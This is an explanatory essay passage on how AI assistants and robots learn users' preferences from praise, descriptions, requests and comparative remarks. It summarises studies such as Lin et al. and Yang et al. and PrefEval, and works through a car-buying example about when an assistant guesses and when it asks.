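Here each w is how much the teacher values a feature, and each f is how much of the message is about that feature. A description is about the features it names, whereas praise applies to everything the robot has just collected.

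The same method would work for cars. If User One says "great" about the used automatic compact, the program credits "used", "automatic" and "compact" equally, although she would rather have a new car. She has to praise other cars before the program can identify which features she liked. If she says "I like compacts", the program can credit the right feature immediately, which may be why it learned most from descriptions.

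A second version of the program made two further assumptions about how people talk. It treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered the weights of features the teacher didn't mention. In live games with new teachers, it earned 42.8% of the possible points, compared with 34.7% for the first version and 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

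The assumption about unmentioned features suited the game but could cause errors elsewhere. When User One says "I like compacts", the program would lower its weight for "new", the feature she values most. She may have left out age because every car on the page was new.

### What a request reveals

People usually talk to an assistant to get something they want now, not to teach it, but the assistant can learn from both what they ask for and how they describe it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, a system that looks only at the choice may conclude that the traveller likes expensive flights, but the traveller's words suggest that the airline was the reason.

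Their model assumes that a speaker has two aims, to get the right item now and to describe her general preferences:

P(words) = α × P(words that pick out the item she wants) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe her preferences)

The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the words.

Suppose that User One has to choose between the new automatic SUV (6) and the used automatic compact (5), and says "the new one, please". The assistant is considering two kinds of buyer, one who cares mostly about age and one who cares mostly about having an SUV. Both would choose this car, so the choice alone leaves the odds at 50–50. "The new one" and "the SUV" identify the car equally well, so a speaker who only wanted to identify it would say each half the time. A speaker who was describing her preferences would say "the new one" 90% of the time if she cared about age and 10% if she cared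 about SUVs. With α at ½, the probabilities are

cares about age: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7

cares about SUVs: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.3

so the assistant should now be 70% sure that she cares about age. If it had assumed that she was only describing her preferences, it would be 90% sure. That would be a mistake if she had said "the SUV, please" simply because it was the easiest way to point to the car.

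Lin and colleagues tested the model with a flight-booking game. One player received a secret set of preferences over eight features, such as price and airline, and told a partner which of three flights to book. The researchers used the players' messages to train and test three versions of the model, and measured how often each could pick the best flight from a new set of three:

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
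|---|---|
| Only which flight the message refers to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only what the message says about preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = ½) | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. Using both sources had a small but statistically significant advantage over using the wording alone. The advantage grew as the game went on, because players kept mentioning the same few features, while each new choice also revealed something about other features.

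The two simpler versions make opposite mistakes. The first fails to use general statements. When a player wrote "i would never fly with delta and american", it learned only which flight the player wanted that time. The second tends to generalise too far. If someone says "I like the cheap JetBlue flight", it can't allow for the possibility that the speaker mentions JetBlue only to identify the flight. Lin and colleagues calculated that a system that always chose the right version to rely on would be correct 62.9% of the time, so the combined model loses almost four percentage points by misjudging how general a remark is. Real travellers may be harder to interpret than the players, who earned points if their partner could book later flights without help.

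### One remark, a direction and a feature

When someone tells a robot to "move farther from the stove", she names a feature (distance from the stove) and a direction (more of it). If she had only picked the better of two movements, the robot would have had to work out which difference between them mattered. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a system that learns from such remarks.

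They first trained it on pairs of robot movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. The system turns every movement and every sentence into a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that adding a sentence's list to a movement's list gives the list for the movement the sentence asks for:

improved movement = movement shown + remark

The system uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from each remark that the user prefers the improved movement both to the one it showed her and to those that other remarks would have produced. She could have asked for any change, so she presumably asked for the one that would help most.

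An assistant can learn a lot about a car buyer from the second inference. Suppose it shows User One the used manual SUV, which has a utility of 0 for her. She could ask for a newer car (4), a smaller one (3) or an automatic (2), and she says "newer". It then shows her the new manual SUV, and she says "smaller" because a compact would raise the utility to 7, whereas an automatic would raise it only to 6. When it shows her the new manual compact, she says "automatic", which leads to her favourite car (9). If her utilities are additive, these three remarks show that she values a new car most, a compact next and an automatic least. The assistant then knows which car she prefers in 27 of the 28 possible pairs. It could not learn nearly as much from three choices between two cars, because these have only eight possible combinations of answers.

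But User Two would make the same three remarks. They lead him from car 2 to cars 5, 7 and 9, and each one is again the best change available. He asked for a smaller car only when looking at a new one, but the assistant would conclude that he prefers compacts among used cars too, and would recommend the used automatic compact (1) over the used automatic SUV (3).

Yang and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, where it had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Ten people each taught it in two ways, by making 20 remarks and by choosing between 20 pairs of movements. They scored the remark-based method 23.9% higher on average. Each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even including typing, because they had to watch only one movement. Nine were satisfied with the time remarks took, and only one with the time comparisons took. But more of them found comparisons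 convenient (eight, versus six for remarks), perhaps because clicking is easier than thinking of something to say. The sample was small, and the system can handle only remarks about objects in its training data.

### Language models that ask and remember

The systems of Sumers, Lin and Yang each needed training data for one narrow task. Large language models removed much of this need because they can read a description of someone's taste without special training. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that they can compete with conventional recommender systems when there is little or no record of a user's past choices. The user can also read and correct a written profile. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* treats such profiles as a way of representing preferences in their own right, not just a stopgap until the system has more data.

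A language model can also ask for what the description leaves out. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had a model interview people before doing a task for them, a method they called generative active task elicitation. The model could, for example, ask open questions or make up borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples that people produced on their own, and people said the interviews took less effort. This may help with the problem that Nunes and colleagues found, since a question about battery life reminds a buyer that she cares about it.

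The assistant has to use the answers later. In 2025 Siyan Zhao and colleagues published PrefEval, a test with 3,000 pairs of a stated preference and a later request. Without a reminder, most of the models they tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns of conversation. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

Reminding the model of everything the user has said could cause the opposite error. If User One asks for help hiring a vehicle to move house, her preference for compacts should probably not count. PrefEval can't detect this mistake because the stated preference applies to all its requests, so a model that applied every preference everywhere could still score highly. A fair test would need to include requests to which the preference doesn't apply. One reason to expect such mistakes is the over-generalisation that Lin and colleagues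 describe. Another is Kirkpatrick and Sterken's finding that many language models treat generic statements as universal.

An assistant can keep a user's statements as text and have the language model reread them for each decision, or it can turn them into an explicit estimate of her utilities. The second approach is older than language models. A music recommender that Wärnestål and colleagues built gives each kind of attribute a weight and each liked or disliked value a strength. In their example, genre has a weight of 0.5 and artist 0.4, while rock has a strength of 5 and the band Creed 6. A rock song by Creed therefore gets at least

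0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.9.

If the user says "Artist is more important than album", the program changes the weights. It also keeps separate records for different situations, so "I like Elvis when I am working" doesn't affect what it plays at a party.

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) compares two ways for a language model to choose among options when given only a person's written priorities. In one, the model repeatedly adjusts the weights in a utility formula, which then ranks all the options. In the other, it picks a winner from each small batch of options until one is left. The formula did best when its form suited the person's preferences, while the batches gave more dependable results across tasks such as booking flights and scheduling exams.

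We expect the same with the two car buyers. An additive formula always ranks the same cars the same way, but it fits only User One. A language model that rereads User Two's words could take into account "but for used cars I'd rather have an SUV" without a special term in a formula. But it may interpret the same sentence differently on different days, and it has no preference weights to check.

### A used compact or a new SUV

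Suppose the assistant has heard only "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" and has to buy a car today. The dealer has one used compact and one new SUV. The ceteris paribus reading doesn't apply, since the cars differ in age, so the assistant must either guess or ask. The table shows how many points each of the two users loses under each policy, compared with getting the better car. In the first case both cars are automatics, and in the second the compact is an automatic and the SUV a manual.

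| Policy | User One, both automatic | User Two, both automatic | User One, manual SUV | User Two, manual SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the compact, as the strong reading requires | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Buy the new car and ignore the remark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ask which of the two cars the user wants | the bother of one question | the same | the same | the same |

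If both cars are automatics, either user would prefer the SUV, so an assistant that knew it was serving one of them would not need to ask. The strong reading does worst here, although it seems closest to the user's words.

With the manual SUV, the two users want different cars. If p is the probability that the buyer is User One, and a point is worth the same to both users, the expected losses are

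buy the compact: 4 × (1 − p)

buy the SUV: 1 × p

The compact is the better guess only if p is above 0.8. The remark is evidence about p. If the two users were equally likely beforehand and User Two is half as likely as User One to say such a thing, p is now ⅔. The assistant should then buy the SUV, even though the user has just said she prefers compacts, because a wrong guess would be much worse for User Two than for User One. Buying the SUV has an expected loss of 0.67 points, so the assistant should ask first if a question would bother the user less than that.

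Real assistants should ask more often than this, because they can't be sure their buyer is like either user. Suppose one buyer in ten can't fit an SUV into her garage and would lose 9 points by getting one. That adds 0.9 points to the expected loss from buying the SUV, which the assistant could avoid by asking. It also matters whether the buyer can return the car.

After asking, the assistant has to decide what to remember. If both cars are automatics, both users will choose the SUV. An assistant that records this as "prefers SUVs after all" will pick the new automatic SUV (6) over the new automatic compact (9) next time, which leaves either user 3 points worse off. It would do better to keep the original sentence along with the two cars and the choice. User One's sentence and choice are consistent, and the assistant can infer from them that age matters more to her than size. It would correctly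 infer the same about User Two, but would still wrongly predict that he prefers compacts among used cars. It can't correct this until it offers him two used cars and lets him choose.
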